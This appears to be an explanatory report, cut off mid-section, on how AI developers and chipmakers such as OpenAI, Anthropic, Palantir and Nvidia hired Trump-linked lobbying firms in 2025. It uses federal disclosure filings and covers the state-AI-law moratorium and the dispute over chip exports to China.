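# Trump-tied lobbying firms hired by AI and chip companies in 2025

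## What lobbying filings show, and which firms had ties to Trump

Lobbying means trying to influence government decisions for a client or employer, usually for pay. It is legal in the United States, and federal law makes part of it public. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) or make the chips it runs on hired Washington lobbying firms with links to him. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hired a firm whose founder raises money for Trump. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, hired outside lobbyists during a dispute over what it could sell to China.

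Public information about these hires comes partly from disclosure forms and partly from news reports. The forms are fairly reliable on money and dates, but they contain almost nothing on why a client chose one firm over another, which is what made the hires newsworthy.

### How disclosure works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires lobbying firms to register their clients with Congress and report on the work every quarter. Companies that lobby through their own employees (in-house lobbying) must register too. But many people who talk to officials for a living fall outside the Act. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, a person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays, the person makes more than one "lobbying contact", and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time the person gives that client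 over any three months. A lobbying contact is a message to or conversation with a covered official, on the client's behalf, about one of the subjects the Act lists. Covered officials include the president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, the top appointees at the agencies, and members of Congress and their staffs.

Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has had to register for a client only if it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. For a company with in-house lobbyists, the threshold is $16,000 in expenses. A firm must file its registration (form LD-1) within 45 days of being retained to make lobbying contacts or of making its second contact, whichever comes first. In one example from the guidance, a client retains a firm on 1 June for thirty days' work on an issue that Congress settles before its July recess. The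 registration is due on 15 July, so the public may not learn of a short campaign until it is over.

Quarterly reports (form LD-2) are due twenty days after the quarter ends. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, the issues, the lobbyists who worked on each issue area, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. For income under $5,000, the firm only has to tick a box. It rounds larger amounts to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000. A company with in-house lobbyists must report its total lobbying expenses, including what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' reported income to the company's total counts the same money twice.

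The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) that 93% of lobbyists who filed quarterly reports could document their income and expenses. This is reassuring about the lobbyists who file, but it provides little information about people who should have registered and never did.

### One report, line by line

On 20 April 2026, the day of the deadline, Ballard Partners (2026) filed its first-quarter report for Viz.ai, a medical AI company in California and a client since 21 May 2025. The firm reported income of $120,000, a rounded figure that represents between $115,000 and $125,000. It chose the issue code for health and described the specific issue as "Promote AI technology in healthcare." Under the guidance, the description should be enough on its own to inform the public of the client's specific issue, and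 it is hard to see how this one is. It names no bill, regulation or payment rule. The only government body listed in the report is the Department of Health and Human Services, not either house of Congress or the White House.

The report lists two lobbyists, Daniel McFaul and Brian Ballard. For McFaul, it gives his former jobs in the House of Representatives, as legislative director to Joe Scarborough and chief of staff to Jeff Miller and then Matt Gaetz. (This Jeff Miller is a former congressman, not the lobbyist of the same name discussed below.) The firm had to disclose these jobs because a filing must list any executive or legislative post covered by the Act that a lobbyist held in the previous twenty years. The field for covered positions is blank for Ballard.

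Ballard, the firm's founder and a Trump fundraiser, brought in a reported $50 million for Trump's 2024 campaign, according to *Trump-Tied Ballard Partners Becomes the Highest-Paid Lobbying Firm in D.C.* (Moore, 2025). The quarterly form has no line for fundraising. Lobbyists also report political contributions twice a year, but that report covers what they and their firms give, not what they raise from other people. The firm's quarterly filing therefore omits the connection that, by most press accounts, draws clients to the firm. Someone using only that filing to look for Trump-tied lobbyists would notice the former congressional aide but miss Ballard.

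Even a complete lobbying registration may not show when a lobbyist worked in government. On the version of the form that the Clerk of the House of Representatives publishes, firms list the positions a lobbyist held but are not asked for the years. Fierce Government Relations registered to lobby for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, effective 1 November 2025. Its filing listed posts at the National Security Council for one lobbyist and at the White House for another, but not which president they served.

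### What the forms leave out

Viz.ai's report lists a single issue, so the whole fee was for that issue. NOTUS's *Trump-Tied Lobbying Firms Are Cashing In*, an analysis of filings for the second quarter of 2025, includes another such case. The law firm Akin reported $1.2 million from Nippon Steel and listed only the Japanese company's merger with US Steel. Most reports list several issues, and firms do not have to divide the fee among them. If a technology company lobbies on chips, energy and copyright through the same firm, outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on each.

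The forms also do not list individual meetings, so two emails to a junior appointee and a dozen dinners with the department's secretary produce the same entry. A chief executive who flies to Washington to meet an official will usually fall short of the 20% test, so the company reports the cost of the trip but does not list the executive as a lobbyist.

The largest gap in the filings is advice. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15% of her time for that client on lobbying; the other spends 25% but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays. Dan Auble of OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, told NOTUS that studies have found twice as many people in government relations as the law requires to register. The reports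 also leave out public affairs work, such as digital campaigns.

*MAGA lobbying firms booming, facilitating access to Trump and his lieutenants*, a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Indiana Lawyer, includes interviews with two former officials who left the White House in August and September 2025. May Mailman started a consultancy, and Trent Morse started a lobbying firm. A cooling-off rule temporarily bars both from lobbying the White House directly, but they can still tell clients how to approach it. Mailman sometimes works alongside Ballard Partners.

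The closest example in AI is Harrison Fields, Trump's principal deputy press secretary from January to August 2025. In April 2026 The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* cited a report by its sister publication PunchUp that Anthropic had been using Fields as a consultant. Fields replied that he was not on the company's staff and did "not lobby on the company's behalf". Anthropic then acknowledged the relationship, according to the *Beast*. If these accounts are correct, no lobbying report has to mention him.

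The *Beast* and PunchUp are the only sources for Harrison Fields's consulting work for Anthropic, and the *Beast* is inconsistent about when it began. It reports in one place that the work started "last year", which would be 2025, and in another that Anthropic confirmed a 2024 start. The 2024 date is hard to reconcile with Fields's federal ethics disclosure, reproduced on ProPublica's *Harrison Fields* page, which lists outside jobs at the Heritage Foundation and, briefly, Right Side Broadcasting, but not Anthropic. The University of Chicago Institute of Politics' *Harrison Fields* page confirms that he worked in the White House and is now senior vice president at CGCN, a lobbying and communications firm. CGCN Group's biography of him adds that he once worked for Pam Bondi in Florida. A start in late 2025, after he had left the White House, would fit these records best, but that is an inference.

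### Kinds of tie, and the firms that had them

Reporters use "Trump-tied" for several kinds of relationship, which probably work in different ways. The president has reason to be grateful to a lobbyist who raised money for him. A firm whose former employee now holds high office can expect that person to know its people and take its calls. A lobbyist who served in the first Trump administration knows how its decisions get made. Others are friends of the president's family. Lobbying filings show only the past service in the administration.

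Ballard Partners had nearly every kind of tie to Trump. Besides raising money, Ballard himself once lobbied in Florida for Trump's business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida's Ballard Rises Fast as Trump Shakes Up DC Lobbying* (2025). One of his partners, Hunter Morgen, worked on trade and immigration in the first Trump administration. The firm's best-known ties were through two former employees, Susie Wiles and Pam Bondi. Wiles joined in 2011, moved to Mercury Public Affairs in 2022 and became White House chief of staff in January 2025. Bondi joined in 2019 and stayed until Trump nominated her for attorney general in 2024. The White House and the Justice Department both rejected any suggestion of favour, and a Justice spokesman told the *Post* that Bondi's earlier work had "no nexus" with her work in office.

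The Wiles connection is easy to overstate. She left Ballard's firm after friction with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and her departure prompted speculation about how well she and Ballard got on, though he calls her a good friend. He also told Bloomberg Government that he gets little time with the president, and by then he had nearly 300 clients.

Both women have since left their posts. Trump announced Bondi's departure on 2 April 2026, according to Axios' *Attorney General Pam Bondi pushed out* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *Former Lobbyists Now Have Unlimited Access to Lead the Agencies They Lobbied* (2026) lists her among eight former lobbyists who had left the administration by late that month, compared with at least 47 who held senior executive posts or were awaiting confirmation. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff on 9 November 2026, and she moved to what Trump called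 his "Political Operation", according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026). The White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026) confirms the succession. Unless Wiles keeps some government post, she is no longer a covered official under the LDA, and a lobbyist who talks to her is not making a lobbying contact.

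Miller Strategies is tied to Trump through fundraising. Jeff Miller, who founded the firm in 2017 and is not related to Stephen Miller, was finance director of Trump's inauguration. In January 2026 he hosted two events that Republicans expected to raise $20 million for their congressional campaigns. Carlos Trujillo, who founded Continental Strategy in 2022, is a fundraiser who advised Trump and served as one of his ambassadors. Mercury's tie is also through Wiles, a former employee who has since left the White House.

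Checkmate Government Relations, a North Carolina firm that opened its Washington office only in 2025, is run by Ches McDowell, a friend of Donald Trump Jr. It has an alliance with Ballard Partners. The remaining two firms have narrower ties to Trump. Michael Best Strategies, the lobbying arm of the law firm Michael Best & Friedrich, is connected to him through Reince Priebus, his first chief of staff in 2017. CGCN is an all-Republican firm, but its tie to Trump is that it now employs Fields.

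Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and BGR Group come up in the same news stories but belong in a different group. They were among the three biggest lobbying firms in Washington in 2024, under a Democratic president, with staff from both parties. A former aide to the House Democratic leadership helps run Brownstein's practice. Both firms also have people who know this administration. Brownstein took on Morse as an adviser, and one of its leaders, Will Moschella, told the *Post* about a "deep bench" from both Trump terms.

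Revenue is a better test of a firm's ties to Trump than whether its staff includes both parties, since Ballard Partners also employs Democrats and its founder calls it "fiercely bipartisan". Ballard earned $24 million in 2020, the last full year of Trump's first term. Its second-quarter revenue rose from only $4.3 million in 2024 to nearly $20.9 million in 2025. Brownstein's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 rose by 6%. BGR is harder to classify. Its second-quarter revenue rose from $11.3 million to $17.7 million, partly because of the new administration, but it had built the earlier base without Trump.

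### The scale of the business in 2025

Ballard Partners reported $88.1 million in revenue in 2025, making it the highest-earning lobbying firm in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at more than 350%. Brownstein followed with $73.9 million and BGR with $71.5 million. Checkmate earned $21.4 million in its first year in Washington.

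New clients paid six lobbying firms $145 million in 2025, according to *K Street's Trump Boom* (Moore, 2026), from the investigative site Sludge. The firms were Ballard, Miller Strategies, Continental, CGCN, Checkmate and Michael Best. Ballard received about $55.6 million of that total from more than 200 clients. Miller Strategies received $27.3 million and Continental $21 million, each from more than 100 clients.

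Moore's examples of new clients include some that signed in the last weeks of 2024, after the election and before the inauguration. The cryptocurrency company Ripple hired Ballard Partners a week after Trump's win, and the data company Palantir hired Miller Strategies a month after it. Including such clients makes sense for measuring the effect of the election, but it means the $145 million can't be treated as the total from contracts signed in 2025.

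The total also covers every industry, including oil, private prisons and health insurance. OpenAI paid Miller Strategies $600,000 for the year, about 0.4% of the total.

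## AI companies' hires from the election to the July 2025 vote on state AI laws

### OpenAI and Miller Strategies

OpenAI made the first hire, Miller Strategies. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) gives 11 November 2024, six days after the election, as the effective date. Jeff Miller signed the form on 20 December, within the 45-day limit, so the public had no record of the hire for the first half of the presidential transition. Although the hire dates from 2024, news stories often treat it as part of the 2025 lobbying boom.

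The form lists two lobbyists, Miller and Jonathan Hiler. Miller has no past government post to declare. Hiler directed legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence in the first Trump administration and has also worked in Congress for the Republicans Pence, Tom Cotton and Jeb Hensarling. Trump and Pence fell out in January 2021, so Hiler's service under Pence probably matters less to Trump than Miller's fundraising does. Hiler's knowledge of Republican offices in Congress may be more useful to a client.

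Miller Strategies declared a single specific issue: "General issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment." That would cover almost anything OpenAI might want from the government. The general issue codes, which are slightly more specific, are science and technology, computers, copyright and patents, and energy. LegiList, a site that indexes lobbying filings, shows the same four codes in all seven of the firm's filings for OpenAI up to early 2026. The energy code probably refers to power for data centres, though the description doesn't mention this.

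OpenAI paid the firm $600,000 in 2025. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, puts the total through the end of that year at $680,000, which implies $80,000 for the last seven weeks of 2024. That total is more than OpenAI paid any other outside firm from 2023 through 2025. Over those three years, Akin Gump received $640,000, DLA Piper $590,000, Mercury Public Affairs $120,000 and Hogan Lovells $20,000.

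Still, Miller Strategies accounted for a modest part of OpenAI's lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total lobbying expenses were $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 for the fourth. These totals should include what the company paid outside firms. Miller's fee averaged $150,000 a quarter, about a sixth of the fourth-quarter total. OpenAI also kept its specialists, including Tony Samp, who leads DLA Piper's AI policy practice, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and once worked for a Democratic senator, Martin Heinrich.

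Mercury, Susie Wiles's former employer, is the other firm on OpenAI's list with a tie to Trump. But Congress.wiki, which compiles disclosure data, lists the lobbyists on the OpenAI account as Jonathan Pyatt, Nicholas Bustos and Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman from Illinois. The hire doesn't seem aimed at Trump, and OpenAI may well have wanted Mercury for its access to Democrats.

### The other hires, in order of date

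The table covers AI developers, software companies and AI investors that hired firms with ties to Trump. A dash marks a detail missing from the filings and press accounts cited in this section.

| Client | Firm | Effective date | Lobbyists and past posts | Declared issue | 2025 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Miller Strategies | 11 November 2024 | Jeff Miller; Jonathan Hiler (Pence's legislative affairs director, congressional aide) | AI research and deployment | $600,000 |
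| Palantir | Miller Strategies | About December 2024 | — | Defence policy and appropriations | $690,000 |
| SoftBank | Miller Strategies | 1 January 2025 | Jeff Miller; James Tyler Grimm (House Republican aide); Lucas Wallwork | AI, technology and energy | $720,000 |
| Palantir | Ballard Partners | January 2025 | — | Government software modernisation | — |
| Zoom | Miller Strategies | February 2025 | — | Video conferencing, among others | $800,000 |
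| Palo Alto Networks | Miller Strategies | 1 March 2025 | Jeff Miller; Jonathan Hiler (as above) | Cybersecurity, including AI-enabled defences | $40,000 in the first quarter |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Miller Strategies | Spring 2025 | — | AI and digital assets | $410,000 |
| OpenAI | Mercury | Probably second quarter of 2025 | Cheri Bustos (Democratic congresswoman); Jonathan Pyatt; Nicholas Bustos | AI policy | $120,000 |
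| Anthropic | Continental Strategy | May 2025 | — | — | $180,000 by autumn |
| Viz.ai | Ballard Partners | 21 May 2025 | Brian Ballard; Daniel McFaul (House Republican aide) | AI in healthcare | — |
| Google Cloud | Continental Strategy | — | — | "AI innovation" | $480,000 |

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and other agencies, hired two Trump-tied firms, Miller Strategies and Ballard Partners, within about three months of the election. Miller worked on defence policy and spending, while Ballard worked on software modernisation, which by 2026 meant lobbying the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Palantir spent more than $3.3 million on outside lobbyists in 2025, about a fifth of it on Miller. The company was also courting the new Pentagon leadership directly. Tech Transparency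 Project's *Working the Refs* says that Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who heads Palantir's defence business, publicly praised Pete Hegseth the day after Trump announced he would nominate him as defence secretary.

Palantir also contributed to the new White House ballroom, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and to the super PAC MAGA Inc., as Moore reported. Public Citizen's *Ballroom Lobby Blitz Report* (2025) found that 17 of the 26 known corporate donors to the ballroom were clients of Ballard Partners, Miller Strategies or Michael Best Strategies, the three firms whose lobbyists were reportedly helping to raise the money. This overlap doesn't show that a lobbyist asked any particular client to give. Large companies with business before the government tend to hire well-connected lobbyists and to donate, and they might do both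 without prompting.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, became a Miller client on 1 January 2025. Congress.wiki's *SoftBank Group Corporation* lists Miller, James Tyler Grimm and Lucas Wallwork as the company's lobbyists. Grimm previously held senior jobs with three House Republicans, Jim Jordan, Darrell Issa and Jason Chaffetz, according to a registration for another client (Miller Strategies, 2026).

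On 21 January, three weeks after SoftBank's hire, Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank appeared with him. All three companies were clients of Miller Strategies, and the firm congratulated them on social media, according to Black (2025), in *Top Five Lobbying Firms Silicon Valley Loves to Hire*.

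The dates don't strongly support the idea that these contracts led to Stargate. InfluenceWatch's *Miller Strategies LLC* shows that Oracle was already one of the firm's largest clients in 2024, so its contract was not a response to the election result. SoftBank had been a client for only twenty days when Stargate was announced, and the three companies presumably did most of the planning before SoftBank hired the firm. Miller could have helped arrange the event or advised on how to pitch the project to Trump, but the filings don't record either. Altman also had his own access, since he gave $1 million to the inaugural fund and Miller was the inaugural committee's finance chair.

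Oracle also lobbies heavily without Miller. In the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), it reported $2.32 million in lobbying expenses for the last quarter of 2025.

Zoom, whose declared issues have the least to do with AI, paid the highest fee in the table. Miller Strategies (2025) reported contacting only the National Security Council and the Department of the Interior for Palo Alto Networks in the first quarter. The council is an obvious choice for a cybersecurity company, but the filing includes no reason for contacting Interior.

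Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose investments include OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, used several lobbying firms at once. From 2023 to 2025 it paid $620,000 to Mehlman Consulting, $420,000 to Cornerstone Government Affairs and $270,000 to BGR, according to the Revolving Door Project. It paid Miller Strategies, a newer hire, $410,000 in less than a year. Like OpenAI, it kept its other lobbying firms after making an expensive new hire.

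Plenty of AI lobbying went to firms with no particular link to Trump. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) counted almost $92 million in lobbying revenue from AI-related filings in the first three quarters of 2025. This total overstates the AI work because many of the filings also list other issues. According to the article, some of the firms most dependent on AI clients were small firms run by former staff of the House Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright and competition law. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, used Invariant, a firm that hired only Democrats until 2014.

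Anthropic had also mostly used other firms. It hired Aquia Group in March 2023 and later the Democratic-aligned Tower 19. It added Continental Strategy in May 2025, and the firm had earned $180,000 by the autumn, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying filings. Continental's founder, Carlos Trujillo, was Trump's ambassador to the Organization of American States, a post the firm lists in a U.S. Senate filing for another client.

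### Ballard Partners' AI clients

OpenAI was not a client of Ballard Partners, though the two names often appear in the same articles. The Revolving Door Project's list of OpenAI's federal lobbying firms from 2023 to early 2026 does not include Ballard, and the published lists of Ballard's clients do not include OpenAI. The two are easy to link by mistake because OpenAI's lobbyist, Jeff Miller, and Ballard's founder both raise money for Trump. Ballard also employs a different Jeff Miller, the former congressman, who appears in Ballard Partners (2026), a filing for a private equity firm. Searching the disclosures for Miller's name could therefore easily lead to the wrong firm.

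Palantir and Viz.ai are the best-documented AI clients of Ballard Partners for 2025. The evidence for Amazon is also fairly strong. Black lists it as a client, along with Google, Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The encyclopedia entry *Ballard Partners*, which takes its client list from OpenSecrets, includes Amazon, Palantir and the business-software company ServiceNow, but not Google or Scale AI. Neither list gives dates. The encyclopedia's list clearly mixes current and former clients, so it can't show that Amazon or ServiceNow hired the firm because of the 2024 election.

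Black's article is therefore the only source linking Google and Scale AI to Ballard. This may be because Ballard also lobbies state governments, work that federal filings would not cover. Scale AI had another lobbying firm, SHW Partners. The firm's registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists its contact as Jason Miller, which is also the name of a longtime adviser to Trump's campaigns. According to Legis1, SHW's work for Scale AI covered defence, appropriations and technology, and ended in July 2026.

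In an interview with Black, Ballard named data centres as one of three areas of booming demand, along with cryptocurrency and critical minerals. He said much of the work was helping clients learn "the nomenclature of the Trump administration". His staff went through clients' public materials and took out diversity commitments, pronouns and carbon pledges that might put off Republican politicians. As with other advice, the firm has to report this work on a disclosure form only if it supports the firm's lobbying.

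### The moratorium on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, many of these companies had a common interest in limiting state AI laws. With no general federal law on AI, states had begun to write their own, and developers might have to comply with dozens of them. Trump's allies in Congress added a moratorium to the Republican tax-and-spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Federal action that overrides or blocks state law is called preemption. The moratorium was an unusually broad form of it because it would not have replaced the state rules with a federal standard.

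OpenAI and Google supported the moratorium, and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Supporters argued that a jumble of state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation. Anthropic argued that AI needed regulation soon and that the country should not wait for Congress.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the bill. Objections from Republican senators had already ensured its defeat, and fewer senators opposed the idea than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, an industry ally who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, voted to remove the moratorium, but by December he was drafting a bill against "burdensome" state rules. That month Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

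None of the declared issues in the table mentions the moratorium or preemption, but the descriptions are so brief that this is weak evidence that none of the Trump-tied firms lobbied on it. For OpenAI, Miller Strategies declared only AI research and deployment, which may or may not include the fight over state laws. Andreessen Horowitz's entry, "AI and digital asset-related issues", is the Revolving Door Project's summary and might omit a more specific phrase in the original.

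OpenAI wrote to the Trump administration in support of preemption, but its lobbying report for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists no bills. It lists only subjects such as AI, cloud computing, copyright and privacy, along with contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. Anthropic was more specific in its report for the third quarter of 2025, after the Senate had voted, which Legis1 describes as listing individual bills and executive orders.

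A later filing, for S-3 Group's work in the first three months of 2026, does mention preemption. The American Innovators Network, an advocacy group to which Andreessen Horowitz belongs, paid the firm $10,000 for that period to press Congress for a preemption law on AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. S-3 Group is not one of the Trump-tied firms, and its fee was much smaller than what Andreessen Horowitz itself paid Miller Strategies.

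These firms' clients were also on opposite sides of the moratorium. In 2025, Continental's paying clients included Google Cloud, whose parent company supported the moratorium, and Anthropic, which opposed it. Continental may have worked on the issue for only one of them, or for neither. Clients that hire a firm for its connections have no guarantee that it will use them only for their side of an issue.

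The *Examiner* gives Anthropic's lobbyists some of the credit for what it calls the company's "legislative victories". The evidence for this is circumstantial. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $920,000 in the second, according to LegiList, as Congress was debating the moratorium. But the company was also lobbying on export controls, data-centre permits and research funding, and the filings don't break down the spending by issue. The *Examiner* also doesn't identify a senator whose mind Anthropic changed. One company's lobbying explains at most a small part of a 99–1 vote, and Continental had been working for Anthropic for two months at most.

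Access to Trump was not enough to get the measure passed. It failed in the Senate, which his party controlled, even though OpenAI had by then retained one of his leading fundraisers for nearly eight months. Republican senators were the reason it failed, and a lobbyist's friendship with the president is a less direct way to influence them than to influence his own staff.

Anthropic had more trouble with the White House. In the last quarter of 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic added three outside lobbying firms at the end of the year, according to a news article reproduced by Mehlman Consulting. Fierce Government Relations, registered from 1 November, was presumably one of them. Around the same time Anthropic hired Avenue Solutions, which advertises its relationships with Democrats.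 It did not hire Ballard Partners until 2026.

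## Nvidia and other chip companies' hires during the 2025 dispute over export controls

There is no sign that Nvidia hired Ballard Partners, Miller Strategies or Continental Strategy. It relied on its own staff, its chief executive and several outside firms, at least two of which reported lobbying only Congress. This is surprising because access to Trump should have been even more useful to Nvidia than to OpenAI. Chip companies were lobbying over export rules, which the Commerce Department can change without Congress, and the president can direct the department. AI developers were lobbying over a moratorium on state AI laws, which needed votes in Congress.

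### How the export rules changed

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The officials who designed these controls saw the chips as a source of military and strategic advantage. Nvidia argues that commercial chips are no more dangerous than airliners or pickup trucks, and that the controls have enriched Huawei, its Chinese competitor.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which controlled sales of AI chips worldwide. Officials feared that China was buying chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass", according to the magazine The Wire China. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May.

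In mid-April, the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia expected the ban to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). In July, the company announced that the government had promised to license H20 sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, urged the Commerce Department to "hold the line" in a letter quoted by S&P Global (2025).

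In August the White House announced a deal that would let Nvidia and its competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) each sell a restricted chip in China and give the government 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief financial officer said later that month that officials had not yet written the deal into a regulation. The Commerce Department had still licensed some sales of Nvidia's chip, the H20, the officer said, so the company might ship some chips without paying the 15%.

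The administration approved further sales to China in December, but Nvidia still needed licences. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs* identifies the licensed chip as the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's best products. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article, overstates the approval by describing it as lifting the ban.

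### Nvidia's own lobbyists

Nvidia registered its in-house lobbyists effective 31 March 2025, two weeks before the government barred the H20. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 lists two of them, Finkle and Stewart Barber. Unusually, the report gives dates for Barber's government jobs, both of which were during Trump's first term. He worked for the US Trade Representative from July 2017 to February 2019 and then at the White House until January 2021.

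The two men lobbied on export controls, including an interim final rule that the report identifies only by the number 00636 and that appears to be the diffusion rule. They contacted both houses of Congress and the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments. Within the Executive Office of the President, they contacted the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nvidia was therefore paying one of Trump's former aides to lobby his staff just before the administration barred its chip.

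By the autumn Nvidia had three more in-house lobbyists, whose past jobs are listed with dates in Nvidia (2026). Zachary Isakowitz worked at the Treasury throughout Trump's first term and then for Michael McCaul, a House Republican who wanted tighter export controls. David Shahoulian held posts at the Department of Homeland Security under Obama and Biden. Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for two Democrats in Congress, Amy Klobuchar and Doris Matsui. Legis1 interprets Rico-Johnson's hiring as a sign that Nvidia expected closer antitrust scrutiny, since Klobuchar is a leading voice on competition in technology.

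### The outside firms

Nvidia used five outside firms in 2025. It hired the Vogel Group, BGR and Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck that year. Tiber Creek Group had worked for it since October 2022 and the Nickles Group since June 2023.

The table also includes Micron, the one chipmaker with a documented link to a Trump-tied firm. A dash marks an unknown detail.

| Client | Firm | Date | Lobbyists and past posts | Declared issue | Fee |
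|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Tiber Creek Group | 26 October 2022 | Probably John Twomey (health department, 2017–2021), Sean Richardson and Tim Molino (both Klobuchar aides), and Drew Cantor (Senate Republican Conference) | International trade; national security | — |
| Nvidia | Nickles Group | 1 June 2023 | Jeff Choudhry; Donald Kent; Luke Holland; Molly Fromm | Semiconductor trade, chip security and competition | $320,000 over four quarters |
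| Nvidia | In-house | 31 March 2025 | Ned Finkle; Stewart Barber (Trade Representative's office and White House, 2017–2021); later Zachary Isakowitz, David Shahoulian and Flynn Rico-Johnson (as above) | Export controls, AI, energy and competition | About $4.9 million for 2025, which should include outside firms |
| Nvidia | Vogel Group | 5 August 2025 | Alex Vogel (Senate Republican leader's counsel); Kathryn Hendrickson (White House, Trade Representative's office, Energy Department); Stephen Borg (House chief of staff); Ali Khimji; Nikhil Dhingra; Ariel Gonzalez | Semiconductor trade; AI | $40,000 in the third quarter |
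| Nvidia | BGR | 14 August 2025 | Dan Greenwood and Joseph Lai (both White House legislative affairs); Erskine Wells, Justin Rzepka and Steven Pfrang (Republican congressional aides) | Semiconductor trade and AI | $120,000 in the fourth quarter |
| Nvidia | Brownstein | Probably third quarter of 2025 | Ten, including Nadeam Elshami (House Democratic leader's chief of staff), John Reising (House Republican leader's deputy chief of staff) and Alice Lugo (Senate Democratic counsel) | International trade in semiconductors | — |
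| Micron | Miller Strategies | — | — | — | $600,000 |

The Tiber Creek names come from ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation*, which covers a single contract and doesn't name the firm, though the record fits Tiber Creek's. Twomey is the only one of the four who held a post in the first Trump administration, in the health department and unrelated to chip exports. The names and fee for the Nickles Group come from Congress.wiki, and those for Brownstein from Legis1. Brownstein's list also includes Edward Randall Royce, presumably Ed Royce, the Republican former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

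The Vogel and BGR contracts began after the White House gave way on the H20 in July, so work under those contracts cannot have contributed to that decision. Vogel's contract began on 5 August and BGR's on 14 August, before and after the 11 August press conference at which Trump discussed the 15% deal. By then, Congress was a greater threat to Nvidia's China sales than the White House.

BGR Government Affairs (2026), the firm's report on its work for Nvidia from October to December 2025, lists "issues related to international trade in the semiconductor industry and artificial intelligence" under both trade and the computer industry. The only contacts it includes are the House and the Senate, so it records no lobbying of the White House or the Commerce Department during the quarter in which the administration approved more sales to China. BGR also described its work as "strategic counsel",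 which could have included advice on how to approach the White House. Such advice would not appear as a contact.

Even the two BGR lobbyists with White House experience, Greenwood and Lai, had worked there in legislative affairs, the office that deals with Congress for the president. Lai and Wells had also been aides to Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee in 2025. That committee writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which threatened Nvidia's exports that autumn.

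BGR's report doesn't name the president these men served. Lai's jobs appear to be listed in reverse order, starting with the White House, then Wicker's office, then the offices of two other Republican senators, George Voinovich and Chuck Hagel. Wicker joined the Senate only at the end of 2007, and a Republican aide is unlikely to have then worked for Obama or Biden, so Lai almost certainly served in Trump's first term. Greenwood's entry has no such clues, and because the form covers twenty years, he could have served in George W. Bush's second term or Trump's first.

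The Vogel Group's registration gives no dates for Hendrickson's government jobs either. It describes her as a former senior associate director at the White House, deputy chief of staff to the US Trade Representative and chief of staff of the Energy Department's renewables office. Her trade background is an obvious fit for Nvidia, but the form alone doesn't show that she was a Trump appointee.

The Vogel Group (2025) also listed only the House and Senate in its third-quarter report. Its description of the work ends "no specific legislation introduced or pending in 2025 Q1". The wording is identical to an entry in Nvidia's own first-quarter report, so someone probably copied it without updating the quarter. Several bills on chip exports were pending by September, so the claim that there was no specific legislation is unreliable.

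### The provision in the defence bill

The most immediate of these threats was the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Supporters wanted to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so a measure that might fail alone has a better chance as part of it.

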